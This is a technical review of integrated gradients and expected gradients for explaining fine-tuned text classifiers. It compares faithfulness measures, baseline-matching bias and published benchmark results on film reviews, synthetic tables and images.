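A τ of 0.50 means the methods put about three quarters of the pairs in the same order. Agreement varied widely from text to text, with standard deviations of 0.23 to 0.29 for DistilBERT.

These figures are probably weak evidence about the effect of real background texts. Neely and colleagues used the padding token as the baseline "where applicable", and both methods can use it. If they also kept Captum's defaults of five draws and no noise, the two methods differed only in how they picked points on the line, and much of the disagreement would be sampling error. The high agreement for the BiLSTM on single texts fits this explanation, since a few random points are enough to estimate the scores when the slopes change little along the line, and DistilBERT's slopes may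 vary more.

Even so, a τ of 0.39 to 0.55 is high compared with most other pairs of methods on DistilBERT. Integrated gradients and LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of a text, had a τ between 0.11 and 0.29. *Order in the Court* (2021), an earlier version of the study, left comparisons between a method and its SHAP variant out of its averages because the algorithms' similarity biases them.

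Other studies show that integrated gradients often disagrees with other methods. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) measured how many of the top *k* tokens two methods share, and every comparison that involved integrated gradients fell into the group with the least agreement. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) found more disagreement between explanation methods on text than on tables. Neither study isolates the effect of replacing a blank baseline with a set of real texts, and no published study appears to have measured that effect on a fine-tuned language classifier.

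A developer can measure how much the two methods agree on a particular classifier, but a single rank correlation would be a poor summary, because most pairs of words in a text consist of two unimportant words, whose order hardly matters. In an SST-2 example from Neely and colleagues, almost all the methods highlighted the word "technically", although the average Kendall's τ between them was only 0.01. If two methods agreed on the first and second most important words in a 20-token text but ordered the other 18 at random, τ would average only about 0.19. Measuring the overlap of the top few words would reveal their agreement on the important words.

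Rank correlation can also overstate how well the two methods agree. In "the film was great", expected gradients scored every word 0.5 higher than integrated gradients did, which kept the order the same but turned three neutral words into evidence for the label. A comparison should include the signs and sizes of the scores as well as their order. It also helps to run expected gradients twice, with different random draws from the same background set. If the two runs agree with each other no better than they agree with integrated gradients, sampling error could account for the whole difference between the methods.

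## How is the faithfulness of word scores tested, and can the test favour one method?

Nobody knows the correct word scores for an ordinary fine-tuned classifier, so when two methods rank the words of a review differently, comparing the rankings cannot show which is closer to what the classifier relied on. Researchers therefore test a consequence of the scores. If a method has found the tokens that matter most, removing them should change the output a lot, and keeping only them should change it very little.

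### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and log-odds

Let p(x) be the probability of the class that the classifier predicts for the text x, and let R be the tokens with the highest scores, such as the top 20%. DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures, which both keep track of that same class after the text changes:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without R)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(R alone)

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. A third measure, log-odds, replaces the tokens in R with a filler token instead of deleting them:

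log-odds = log [p(x with R replaced) / p(x)]

Lower (more negative) log-odds scores are better. Despite the name, the formula compares probabilities, not odds. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) uses all three measures, with zero padding as the filler for log-odds. Its printed formula for comprehensiveness reverses the two probabilities, but its results follow the usual sign. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) calls comprehensiveness "sensitivity".

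In an invented example, a classifier labels "the plot was dull and lifeless" as "negative" with probability 0.96. Two explanations each have two top tokens.

| Top tokens | p without them | Comprehensiveness | p of them alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull, lifeless | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| plot, dull | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.93 | 0.03 |

The first explanation scores clearly better on comprehensiveness, but the two hardly differ on sufficiency because "dull" alone is enough for the label. If replacing "dull" and "lifeless" with padding lowers the probability from 0.96 to 0.60, the log-odds score is log(0.60/0.96), or about −0.47. The logarithm gives extra weight to very small probabilities. A fall from 0.96 to 0.10 scores −2.26 and a fall to 0.01 scores −4.56, while comprehensiveness rises only from 0.86 to 0.95.

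All three measures use only the ranking of the tokens, so they cannot detect a uniform shift in the scores like the one in "the film was great". A test of completeness, which checks the total of the scores, would not help either, because integrated and expected gradients both pass, each against its own reference. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists completeness among the faithfulness measures in use and notes that methods with this property pass trivially.

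### Lost information or strange input?

Removing the two adjectives from the example review leaves "the plot was and". No reviewer writes like that, so the classifier was not trained on such text. A fall in probability could mean that the classifier has lost the evidence it relied on, or that it responds erratically to unfamiliar input. This objection applies more to sufficiency than to comprehensiveness, because keeping the top 20% of tokens removes the other 80%.

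In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) describe a film-review classifier that gave "The beautiful images and solemn words" a 99.1% probability of being positive. They replaced the tokens one by one with the unknown-word token, in the order of their integrated gradients scores. Replacing "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowered the probability to 71.7%. It then rose to 86.0% when they replaced "The" and to 94.8% when they replaced "and", which left only "words". The label stayed positive throughout, even though the tokens ranked highest were sensible choices.

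Crothers and colleagues also compared the classifiers' internal representations of whole and masked texts. In a two-dimensional projection, masking just two important tokens in short reviews moved their representations far from those of ordinary reviews. Such projections can distort distances, but masking more tokens also moved the average representation further away.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, found that unfamiliar inputs are less of a concern with fine-tuned models. They altered film-review sentences by erasing tokens, inserting unknown-word or mask tokens, or hiding tokens from the model's attention. They counted an altered sentence as unfamiliar if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. For a small Gemma model fine-tuned on the task, at most 2.3% of the altered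 sentences were unfamiliar. For a general instruction-following version of Gemma, the share ranged from 20% to almost 100%.

This result is only partly reassuring, because Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh cite evidence that fine-tuning weakens the general knowledge of language that helps a model detect odd text. A fine-tuned classifier may therefore give erratic outputs for a strange sentence without detecting that it is strange.

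### Retraining on the altered texts

One way to answer the objection is to train the classifier on texts with gaps. In Hooker and colleagues' remove-and-retrain test (ROAR), the researcher removes the top-scored tokens from every training and test text, trains a new classifier on what remains, and measures how far its accuracy falls. Because the new classifier has learned from texts with gaps, a loss of accuracy is more likely to reflect lost information.

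However, the test then measures a different classifier from the one the scores explain. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a model that uses only one of two closely related features. An explanation could identify that feature correctly, but a model retrained without it would use the other and lose little accuracy. Similarly, if a film-review classifier relied only on adjectives, one retrained without them could use star ratings instead, and the correct explanation would look poor.

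*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) reduces this problem by removing a few tokens at a time, then retraining the model and recomputing the explanation before removing more. The results depended on both the model and the task. They also revealed another problem, called class leakage. On one question-answering task, a RoBERTa model's accuracy rose after two tokens that integrated gradients had ranked highest were removed. Leakage can occur because the pattern of gaps depends on the label. If the removed tokens are the praise in positive reviews and the criticism in negative ones, the retrained classifier can learn that a review with only complaints left was originally positive.

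### Fine-tuning with random masks

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, avoid retraining by including masked texts in the classifier's original training. They leave half of each training batch unmasked. For each text in the other half, they draw a random masking rate between 0% and 100% and mask about that share of the tokens at random. The classifier can then process a text with any number of masks, so the same classifier that makes the predictions can be used in the faithfulness test.

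Experiments with masked training used RoBERTa on 16 datasets, with five training runs for each. Performance on whole texts did not fall, although training took roughly twice as many passes through the data and some runs on artificial question-answering tasks were unstable. A fully masked text reveals only its length, so a sensible classifier should do at least as well on such texts as one that always guesses the most common class. The classifiers trained with masks met this standard, while ordinary fine-tuned ones fell below it.

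Madsen and colleagues also compared the network's internal values on masked test texts with its values on randomly masked validation texts. Only the classifiers trained with masks showed no significant difference consistently. A statistical test of this kind can find signs that an input is unfamiliar but can't prove that it is familiar.

The test masks the 10% of tokens that the explanation scores highest, recomputes the scores on the masked text, masks another 10%, and continues until every token is masked. The result is the area between the classifier's performance curve under random masking and its curve under the explanation's order. A larger area is better, and a negative one means that the explanation did worse than random masking. On SST-2 film reviews, leave-one-out, which scores each token by masking it alone, reached 51.6%. Integrated gradients with signed scores reached 31.8%,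 and the signed gradient times the input reached −3.7%. A search for the most damaging masking order reached 56.4%.

These results are more convincing than those of an ordinary masking test because the classifiers had been trained on masked inputs. However, they apply only to classifiers trained this way, and a developer who retrains an existing classifier with masks is testing a new classifier. The test also resembles some of the methods it is used to compare. Leave-one-out inserts masks, as the test does, and the search directly optimises the test's result, whereas integrated gradients started from zero vectors rather than masks.

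### When the baseline matches the replacement token

Integrated gradients with a mask baseline measures how the output changes between a fully masked text and the real one. A test that inserts masks measures nearly the same change, but for only some of the tokens. Expected gradients with training texts compares the review with other reviews, so it could do worse on this test even if its scores reflect that comparison correctly.

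To show the problem with numbers, suppose a classifier adds up points for each token. "Slow" is worth 1.0 point, "long" is worth 0.8, and the mask token is worth 0. Background tokens are worth an average of 0.5 at the position of "slow" and 0.1 at the position of "long".

| | slow | long |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients from the mask | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Fall in output when the test inserts a mask | 1.0 | 0.8 |
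| Expected gradients | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Average fall when the test inserts a background token | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Each method's scores perfectly predict the result of the test that replaces words the way that method does, but they rank the words incorrectly on the other method's test. Although both methods describe the classifier correctly, which one ranks higher depends entirely on the replacement.

In a nonlinear network, the advantage is less symmetrical. Infidelity, a measure from Yeh and colleagues, can illustrate this because it uses the sizes of the scores. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give its formula as

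infidelity = E[(φ · I − [F(x) − F(x − I)])²],

where I is a random change to the input and φ holds one number per input. Lower is better. For the two path methods, φ can be the average slopes, before multiplication by the distance from the baseline. Take the earlier function min(x₁ + x₂, 1) at the input (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), both average slopes are 0.5. If the test moves the input to (0, 0), the slopes predict a fall of 1, which is correct, so infidelity is zero. Completeness guarantees this for any network when the test moves the whole input to the baseline.

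With a background set that is half (0, 0) and half (0, 1), expected gradients has average slopes of 0.25 and an infidelity of 0.25 on the same test. If the test instead draws its replacements from that background set, integrated gradients has an infidelity of 0.125 and expected gradients about 0.156. Expected gradients does worse even on the test that matches it, because its completeness holds only on average over the baselines, not for each one. Matching the test to the method can therefore favour a method with a single baseline more reliably than one with a distribution of baselines.

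Sturmfels and colleagues raised the question of matching for images in the *Distill* article *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*. They explained 1,000 correct predictions with several baselines, then replaced the top-ranked pixels with either the average value or a blurred version. The blurred baseline did especially well on the blurring test, as matching would predict. But expected gradients with training images and a baseline of uniform noise also did well on these tests, although neither matched the replacement. They left for future work whether the noise baseline would improve if the test inserted noise, and whether training images would do even better if the test inserted parts of another image.

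### Evidence of matching on text

The clearest evidence on text comes from *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021), which compared two methods of scoring words on the same BERT classifiers. Leave-one-out here scores a word by deleting it. Input marginalization, from *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020), uses BERT to propose replacements for the word and averages the classifier's output over them. Two tests removed up to 20% of the tokens, one by deleting them and the other by replacing them with tokens proposed by BERT. The table gives the area under the probability curve, where lower is better.

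| Dataset | Test | Input marginalization | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Delete tokens | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| SST-2 | Refill with BERT | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| e-SNLI | Delete tokens | 0.391 | 0.251 |
| e-SNLI | Refill with BERT | 0.282 | 0.333 |

On both datasets, the method that removes words in the same way as the test scores best. Pham and colleagues argue that this bias extends in principle to comprehensiveness and sufficiency. When they retrained the classifiers after removing the top tokens, input marginalization was no better than leave-one-out, even when BERT replaced the removed tokens. Both methods in the table score a word by deleting or replacing only that word. Pham and colleagues also tested LIME, which removes several words at once, but they did not test integrated or expected gradients.

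*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) also acknowledges that a method which scores tokens by zeroing them should in theory set the upper bound on performance in deletion and insertion tests that track probability. The paper counts label changes instead, and says this should weaken the method's advantage.

The most useful evidence on integrated gradients comes from *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023), which explained fine-tuned classifiers using padding and mask baselines. For BERT on SST-2, changing the baseline from padding to masks improved the method's log-odds from −0.658 to −0.981 and its comprehensiveness from 0.235 to 0.345.

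Some of the improvement in log-odds may come from the baseline matching the filler token used in the test. Gradient times input has no baseline, so its results should be the same in both sets of experiments, but its log-odds changed from −0.454 to −0.263, probably because the filler token changed along with the baseline. Its comprehensiveness stayed at 0.092, which suggests that this test did not change. Under Sanyal and Ren's definition, which Enguehard followed, comprehensiveness is measured by deleting words, so there is no filler to match. Integrated gradients improved on that measure too, so the mask baseline probably has an advantage beyond matching, perhaps because BERT was pretrained on text containing masks.

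Other results suggest that the choice of replacement sometimes matters little. Lu found that Shapley-based methods performed similarly whether the test inserted padding or deleted words. For Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's fine-tuned Gemma model, the rankings of explanation methods agreed well across seven kinds of replacement, including text that another language model wrote to fill the gaps. Matching is most likely to change which method ranks higher when two perform about equally.

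A fair comparison of integrated and expected gradients should therefore test every baseline with every replacement. A developer could score the words in the same reviews using masks, padding and training texts as baselines, then test each set of scores by deleting tokens and by replacing them with masks, padding and words from other reviews. If a method wins only when the replacement matches its baseline, the win is weak evidence that its scores are more faithful.

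### Do the measures recognise a faithful explanation?

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) tested six measures of faithfulness in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*. They counted how often each measure rated a real explanation as more faithful than random scores, using 8,000 pairs for each dataset and model. The real explanations came from integrated gradients, plain gradients, LIME and leave-one-out. The table shows the results for fine-tuned BERT classifiers, averaged over three datasets, and the average number of times each measure runs the classifier per text.

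| Measure | What it records | Prefers the real explanation | Runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Fall in probability without the top tokens | 76.7% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | Fall in probability with only the top tokens | 73.6% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | Correlation between scores and probability as tokens are added | 73.3% | 87.1 |
| Fraction of tokens | Share of tokens to remove before the label changes | 67.6% | 39.4 |
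| Correlation | Correlation between a token's score and the effect of removing it | 66.9% | 87.1 |
| Most informative token | Whether removing the top token changes the label | 8.1% | 1 |

The last measure does badly because removing one token rarely changes the label, so most pairs tie. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency because they take little computation and are comparatively good at distinguishing real explanations from random ones. But even comprehensiveness did not score the real explanation higher in almost a quarter of the pairs, so its result on a single review is weak evidence.

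The comparison assumes that a real explanation is almost always more faithful than a random one. This is plausible on average, but some real methods do no better than chance on some classifiers. Leave-one-out and LIME also score words by removing them, which may make their explanations easier to tell from random ones using removal-based measures. Separating real explanations from random ones is an easy test, and a measure that passes it could still be biased towards one of two reasonable baselines.

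*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) examines the opposite case, classifiers that had no real signal to learn. A method that still favours certain words or positions should then test as unfaithful. According to the paper, this will probably be hard to detect, because removing a word may have little effect on a classifier that does not rely on any particular word.

### Comparisons between classifiers

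Crothers and colleagues show that comparing masking scores across classifiers can mislead. Their fidelity score is 1 minus the average share of tokens they had to mask before the label changed. On Wikipedia comments, BERT and RoBERTa classified toxicity about equally well, with F1 scores (a measure of classification accuracy) of 90.3 and 90.7. But with the same explanation method, BERT's fidelity score was 30.4% and RoBERTa's was 11.8%. Masking never changed RoBERTa's label on 86% of the comments, compared with 9% for BERT.

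About 91% of the comments in the dataset were harmless, and removing words from a harmless comment should seldom make it toxic. RoBERTa was therefore often correct to keep the same label, although the measure penalised it for doing so. Crothers and colleagues conclude that such scores can compare explanations of one classifier but not the interpretability of different classifiers. Comparing a score for integrated gradients on BERT in one paper with a score for expected gradients on RoBERTa in another therefore can't show which method is more faithful.

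The tokenizer can also distort the test. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) replaces single letters with a placeholder to test models that read DNA. In a model that groups several letters into each token, the placeholders also changed how the tokenizer divided the sequence. The test therefore mixed the effect of removing evidence with the effect of dividing the sequence differently, which shrank the differences between explanation methods. A text classifier could have the same problem if a test changes characters and then tokenizes the text again. Replacing whole tokens after tokenization avoids this.

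### Choosing a measure for the question

Shanklin and colleagues argue that measurement error does not fully explain why the measures disagree. They prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each rank two explanations of the same output in the opposite order from another of the three. Measures differ in which altered inputs they compare with the original, which model responses count in an explanation's favour, and how they combine the results. The general idea of faithfulness does not settle these choices, so they have to be justified by what the explanation is for.

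Removing tokens is a reasonable test for a developer who wants to know which words a classifier needs, provided that the classifier can handle the gaps. Inserting words from ordinary comments would be a better test for the content moderator, who wants to know why one comment stood out. A mask test would count it as an error if an explanation answered the moderator's question instead of the developer's.

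## Which method has proved more faithful?

On fine-tuned language classifiers, integrated gradients has usually scored better than GradientSHAP, an implementation of expected gradients. This is weak evidence about expected gradients with real texts as baselines, because the published comparisons either appear to use the same blank token as the baseline for both methods or don't report GradientSHAP's baselines. Changing the blank token has also altered the results of integrated gradients by more than the typical gap between the two methods. Expected gradients has done better on synthetic tables and in some image tests, but there are reasons to doubt that those results carry over to text.

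### Head-to-head results on film reviews

Two papers report results for both methods on the same fine-tuned classifiers. Sanyal and Ren explained DistilBERT, RoBERTa and BERT classifiers of film reviews, using all 1,821 test sentences from SST-2 and random samples of 2,000 reviews each from IMDb and Rotten Tomatoes. Enguehard followed the same design and ran it twice, once with padding as the baseline and once with masks. Each paper proposes a new method, so the researchers had no stake in which of the two older ones did better.

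The table gives comprehensiveness for the top 20% of tokens, where higher is better. The first number in each cell is for integrated gradients and the second is for GradientSHAP.

| Dataset and model | Sanyal and Ren's experiment | Enguehard's, padding | Enguehard's, masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, DistilBERT | 0.248 / 0.216 | 0.251 / 0.191 | 0.445 / 0.303 |
| SST-2, RoBERTa | 0.222 / 0.168 | 0.227 / 0.146 | 0.405 / 0.261 |
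| SST-2, BERT | 0.237 / 0.225 | 0.235 / 0.146 | 0.345 / 0.219 |
| IMDb, DistilBERT | 0.182 / 0.185 | 0.186 / 0.117 | 0.534 / 0.289 |
| IMDb, RoBERTa | 0.226 / 0.129 | 0.169 / 0.110 | 0.441 / 0.204 |
| IMDb, BERT | 0.107 / 0.190 | 0.117 / 0.088 | 0.302 / 0.172 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, DistilBERT | 0.208 / 0.156 | 0.208 / 0.147 | 0.341 / 0.237 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, RoBERTa | 0.149 / 0.128 | 0.151 / 0.103 | 0.354 / 0.194 |
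| Rotten Tomatoes, BERT | 0.203 / 0.235 | 0.201 / 0.161 | 0.307 / 0.204 |
| Average | 0.198 / 0.181 | 0.194 / 0.134 | 0.386 / 0.231 |

Both papers also report sufficiency and log-odds, which makes 27 comparisons per experiment. In Enguehard's experiments, integrated gradients scored better in all 27 with masks and in 26 with padding. For DistilBERT on SST-2 with masks, for example, its log-odds score was −1.96 against −1.32 for GradientSHAP, and its sufficiency was 0.151 against 0.258 (lower is better for both).

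Sanyal and Ren's results are much closer, with 16 wins for integrated gradients and 11 for GradientSHAP. GradientSHAP won eight of nine comparisons on BERT, three of nine on DistilBERT and none on RoBERTa. Neither paper gives error margins for these scores, so some of the narrow wins may be due to chance.

### Did GradientSHAP use real texts?

Enguehard's experiments probably did not vary the baseline, because Enguehard describes it as a single token, either padding or the mask. If GradientSHAP and integrated gradients used the same constant baseline, any consistent gap between them would come from GradientSHAP's random sampling or from added noise.

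The paper reports 50 interpolation steps for every method except Sanyal and Ren's. GradientSHAP takes random draws instead of steps, so it is unclear whether it used 50 draws or a common default of five. If a word affects the output only along one fifth of the line, five random draws would all miss that stretch about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), while 50 evenly spaced steps would put about ten points in it. The 53 wins for integrated gradients may therefore show only that many regular points work better than a few random ones.

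Sanyal and Ren used padding as the baseline for integrated gradients, but they do not give GradientSHAP's baselines or number of draws in their description of the experiments. GradientSHAP's settings probably differed from those in the later paper. Its comprehensiveness for DistilBERT on IMDb fell from 0.185 to 0.117, while the scores for gradient times input (0.081 and 0.082) and integrated gradients (0.182 and 0.186) were nearly the same in both papers. These are averages over 2,000 reviews, so luck in the random draws should mostly cancel out.

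GradientSHAP did better than integrated gradients on BERT, scoring 0.190 against 0.107 on IMDb. Sampling error is unlikely to explain this lead, since random errors usually make a ranking worse. If Sanyal and Ren gave GradientSHAP a more varied set of baselines, the result would support averaging over baselines. But the lead could equally come from added noise, or from padding being a poor baseline for that classifier.

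### A larger effect from the baseline

In Enguehard's two experiments, switching the baseline from padding to masks raised the average comprehensiveness of integrated gradients by 0.19. That is more than the average gap between the two methods, which was 0.06 with padding and 0.15 with masks. GradientSHAP with masks beat integrated gradients with padding on comprehensiveness for eight of the nine classifiers, but the same comparison on sufficiency split five to four.

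A change in the test probably doesn't explain the improvement, since gradient times input, which has no baseline, averaged 0.086 in the padding experiment and 0.085 in the mask experiment. More precise integration doesn't explain it either. On BERT and SST-2, raising the number of steps from 50 to 250 improved integrated gradients' comprehensiveness only from 0.345 to 0.352.

*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) provides more evidence about the baseline, although it did not test GradientSHAP or expected gradients. Its method replaces the straight path with one that passes close to real words, and it starts from mask tokens instead of padding tokens. The method beat ordinary integrated gradients on comprehensiveness for both DistilBERT and BERT on all three film-review datasets.

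The baseline may account for much of that gain. Their SST-2 scores for ordinary integrated gradients are identical to Sanyal and Ren's, which came from a padding baseline. When Enguehard used a mask baseline instead, ordinary integrated gradients scored higher than the new method on all six combinations of model and dataset, although the comparison is between papers and the IMDb samples differed. For DistilBERT on SST-2, it scored 0.445, compared with 0.389 for the new method.

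Sinha Roy and Kundu also offer a possible reason masks do better. They ran texts made entirely of masks or padding through a model and recorded its output, which should be near zero for a neutral baseline. The output for masks was 0.05 at 25 tokens and 0.07 at 100 tokens, compared with 0.80 and 1.12 for padding. But with a single token, the two were almost equal, at 1.36 for masks and 1.40 for padding, so masks were neutral only in longer texts.

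### Later comparisons on text

No paper published in 2025 or 2026 appears to compare expected gradients, using real texts as baselines, with integrated gradients on a fine-tuned language classifier, though several make similar comparisons.

*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* compares integrated gradients with GradientSHAP and other methods on BERTAgent, a RoBERTa model that rates how strongly a text expresses agency (a focus on pursuing goals). The texts were film reviews, two sets of tweets and women's stories about verbal aggression. The researchers chose integrated gradients as the best combination of performance and computing requirements, so they did not base their choice on faithfulness alone. BERTAgent also predicts a number instead of a class.

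*DeepFaith* (2025) reports the opposite result on text, but the models it explains were not fine-tuned from a pretrained language model. They are an LSTM, an older kind of network, and a plain Transformer, which classify IMDb reviews by sentiment or AG News articles by topic. The paper ranks each explanation method on ten measures of faithfulness and averages the ranks, so a lower average is better.

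| Dataset and model | Integrated gradients | GradientSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb, LSTM | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| IMDb, Transformer | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| AG News, LSTM | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| AG News, Transformer | 5.9 | 4.2 |

Integrated gradients used a zero baseline and 20 steps. GradientSHAP used five draws, with baselines that the paper does not state. Five draws were evidently enough for a good result on these models, so sampling error is a less certain explanation for GradientSHAP's poor results elsewhere.

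The AG News results look unreliable, and without them each method wins once. Integrated gradients and the plain gradient have identical scores, to three decimal places, on eight of the ten measures for the LSTM and nine for the Transformer. Two different methods should not agree so closely, so the researchers may have computed or recorded one of them incorrectly.

Other recent work covers only part of the question. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) qualitatively compares integrated gradients with SHAP and an attention-based method on a DistilBERT classifier fine-tuned on SST-2, but it does not include expected gradients. *XU-RS* (2026) uses expected gradients with real texts as baselines. It draws them from the training questions of MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, cuts or pads them to the length of the input, and keeps the input's attention mask. It uses the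 resulting scores to explain a language model's uncertainty about its selected answer. Applying the same procedure to a text classifier could supply the missing comparison between expected gradients and integrated gradients.

### Finding words that researchers planted

Tests that remove tokens cannot show which explanation is correct, but Bastings and colleagues knew the correct one for their classifiers because they had planted the tokens that determined the label. In the simplest version of their test, one token means "positive" and another means "negative". In the second, the token counts only if a further special token is present, and in the third, the order of two tokens decides the label. They applied each version to SST-2, IMDb and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, which gave nine combinations.

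They then checked that the classifiers used the planted tokens. On test texts where only these tokens indicated the label, the BERT classifiers were at least 99.7% accurate, while classifiers trained on the original data were right half the time. Precision is the share of the planted tokens that appear among an explanation's one or two highest-scoring tokens.

Bastings and colleagues count eight configurations of integrated gradients, combining a zero or mask baseline, logits or probabilities, and 100 or 1,000 steps. Their results also include a padding baseline. The table shows precision on BERT with 1,000 steps for three of the nine combinations, and the average over all nine.

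| Baseline and output | SST-2, one token | SST-2, ordered pair | IMDb, one token | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masks, logit | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Masks, probability | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Zero vectors, either output | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Padding, logit | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Padding, probability | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.27 |

The same method on the same classifier can find nearly all the planted tokens or very few. For the single token in IMDb reviews, precision ranged from 0.21 to 0.99. Explaining the logit instead of the probability raised the average from 0.46 to 0.65 with a mask baseline and from 0.27 to 0.36 with a padding baseline. Using 1,000 steps instead of 100 made almost no difference, except for the second type of shortcut when explaining the probability with a mask baseline.

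Precision and comprehensiveness have different units, so the gap between integrated gradients and GradientSHAP is not directly comparable with this spread. Masks do much better than padding as a baseline in both kinds of test, though. The planted-token test is stronger evidence for this because it doesn't replace any tokens, so masks cannot gain from matching the test's filler. In Enguehard's experiments, where the units are the same, changing the baseline had a larger effect than changing the method for eight of the nine classifiers.

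The results for zero vectors are identical to those of gradient times input in all nine combinations, whether the method explained logits or probabilities. BERT's layer normalization could be the cause. Before its first attention layer, BERT rescales the vector at each position to a standard size. If the method shrinks the whole vector towards zero, including the part that encodes position, this step undoes the shrinking, and the classifier's output stays the same along nearly the whole line from zero to the input. The gradient grows as the vectors shrink, but by the same factor for every token, so averaging gradients along the line ranks the tokens the same way as a single gradient at the input. A completeness check should expose this problem.

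Even the best version of integrated gradients did worse than simpler methods on BERT. LIME averaged 0.83 with 3,000 altered copies of each text, and the L2 norm of the plain gradient averaged 0.98. On an LSTM, integrated gradients with a zero baseline averaged 0.88, twice its score on BERT. Good results on an LSTM, like those in DeepFaith, therefore don't reliably predict how a method will perform on a fine-tuned language model.

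The plain gradient has weaknesses that this test does not detect. *Explanation Bias is a Product* measured how strongly methods favour certain positions in a text regardless of content. For BERT, the plain gradient had a stronger position bias than integrated gradients in all six comparisons. Sufficiency did not reveal this bias, because the plain gradient scored 0.00, as did other methods.

Bastings and colleagues did not test expected gradients, and they used one trained copy of each classifier. Adding expected gradients would be simple and fair, because the test uses no replacement token that could favour either method. But about a sixth of the training texts contain a planted shortcut, so a background set drawn from the training texts would include some with the same shortcut as the input. Comparisons with those texts would give the planted tokens little credit. A researcher could run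 the test with and without those texts in the background set.

### Synthetic tables

The strongest statistical result in favour of expected gradients comes from the paper that introduced it. Erion and colleagues used an artificial table with 60 numerical features, some in groups of three that were almost perfectly correlated. They trained a model on 900 rows and explained its output on 100 others, drawing 200 background rows for expected gradients.

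The comparison scored the explanations on 18 measures. One replaces features with their average values, starting with those that the explanation ranks as least positive, and records the area under the curve of the model's output. On this measure, where higher is better, expected gradients scored 3.731, integrated gradients 3.667 and the plain gradient 0.096. The other measures vary the order of the features, whether the test keeps or removes the important ones, and what it puts in place of removed features.

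Expected gradients beat integrated gradients on 17 of the 18 measures and narrowly lost on the other, by 0.919 to 0.920. Erion and colleagues report *p* = 7.2 × 10⁻⁵. This is the probability of at least 17 heads in 18 tosses of a fair coin:

(18 + 1)/2¹⁸ ≈ 0.000072.

The calculation assumes that the measures are independent, but they all test the same explanations of the same model on the same data, and many differ only in how they fill gaps. A method that scores better on one measure is likely to score better on the others, so the evidence is weaker than the *p*-value suggests. The test also does not account for the size of each win, and a lead of 3.731 to 3.667 is less than 2%.

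Expected gradients' lead does not seem to come from a match between its baseline and the test. On the measures that use signed scores, the lead was 0.06 to 0.07 when the test filled in missing values with averages and 0.06 to 0.08 when it resampled them from the data. On a second synthetic tabular dataset, whose features were independent, expected gradients won or tied on every measure.

A small lead should be expected on such data, because the label in the second table is a linear function of features that average zero. If the model had learned that function exactly, expected gradients would equal integrated gradients from the average row, which is the zero baseline. A text classifier is far from linear, and a zero embedding is nothing like an average review, so the gap between the methods could be much larger on text and could favor either method.

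Tests on real tabular data have not confirmed the result. *DeepFaith* tested both methods on two small networks, one predicting age group from body measurements and one classifying wholesale customers by their spending. Integrated gradients had the better average rank on both (2.8 against 4.7 and 5.2 against 7.3). However, GradientSHAP used only five draws, far fewer than the 100 to 200 that Erion and colleagues found necessary for stable averages on their synthetic data.

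### Images and 3D shapes

In the *Distill* experiments on images, expected gradients did well, but so did integrated gradients with a single image of random noise as the baseline. The experiments therefore do not show that a baseline has to come from real data, or that a method needs more than one baseline.

Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) ran the largest benchmark to include both methods, reported in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. They tested 17 explanation methods on photographs, medical scans, satellite images and 3D data, using several networks for each. Eleven of their 20 measures concern faithfulness. They conclude that expected gradients consistently ranks among the top methods for faithfulness, and recommend it as a starting point, especially when a baseline is hard to choose.

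Their figures are less consistent than this conclusion. The table shows the average rank over the faithfulness measures, where lower is better.

| Kind of data | Integrated gradients | Expected gradients | Methods ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | about 9 | about 6 | 17 |
| 3D volumes, such as organ scans | 8.6 | 7.0 | 17 |
| Point clouds, shapes stored as sets of points | 7.5 | 8.0 | 14 |

On point clouds, expected gradients did slightly worse than integrated gradients and placed in the middle of the methods tested. On volumes, three of the eleven measures ranked all 17 methods in the same order, so together they provide little more evidence than one of them would.

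On images, *DeepFaith* instead found that integrated gradients had a better average rank than expected gradients in five of six combinations of dataset and network. Both datasets, ImageNet photographs and retina scans, and all three types of network are also in Klein and colleagues' benchmark. Expected gradients used 40 draws and a little noise, and these settings may have contributed to the result. The paper also prints identical detailed results for two of the combinations, presumably by mistake. Even so, the advantage of expected gradients on images is uncertain.

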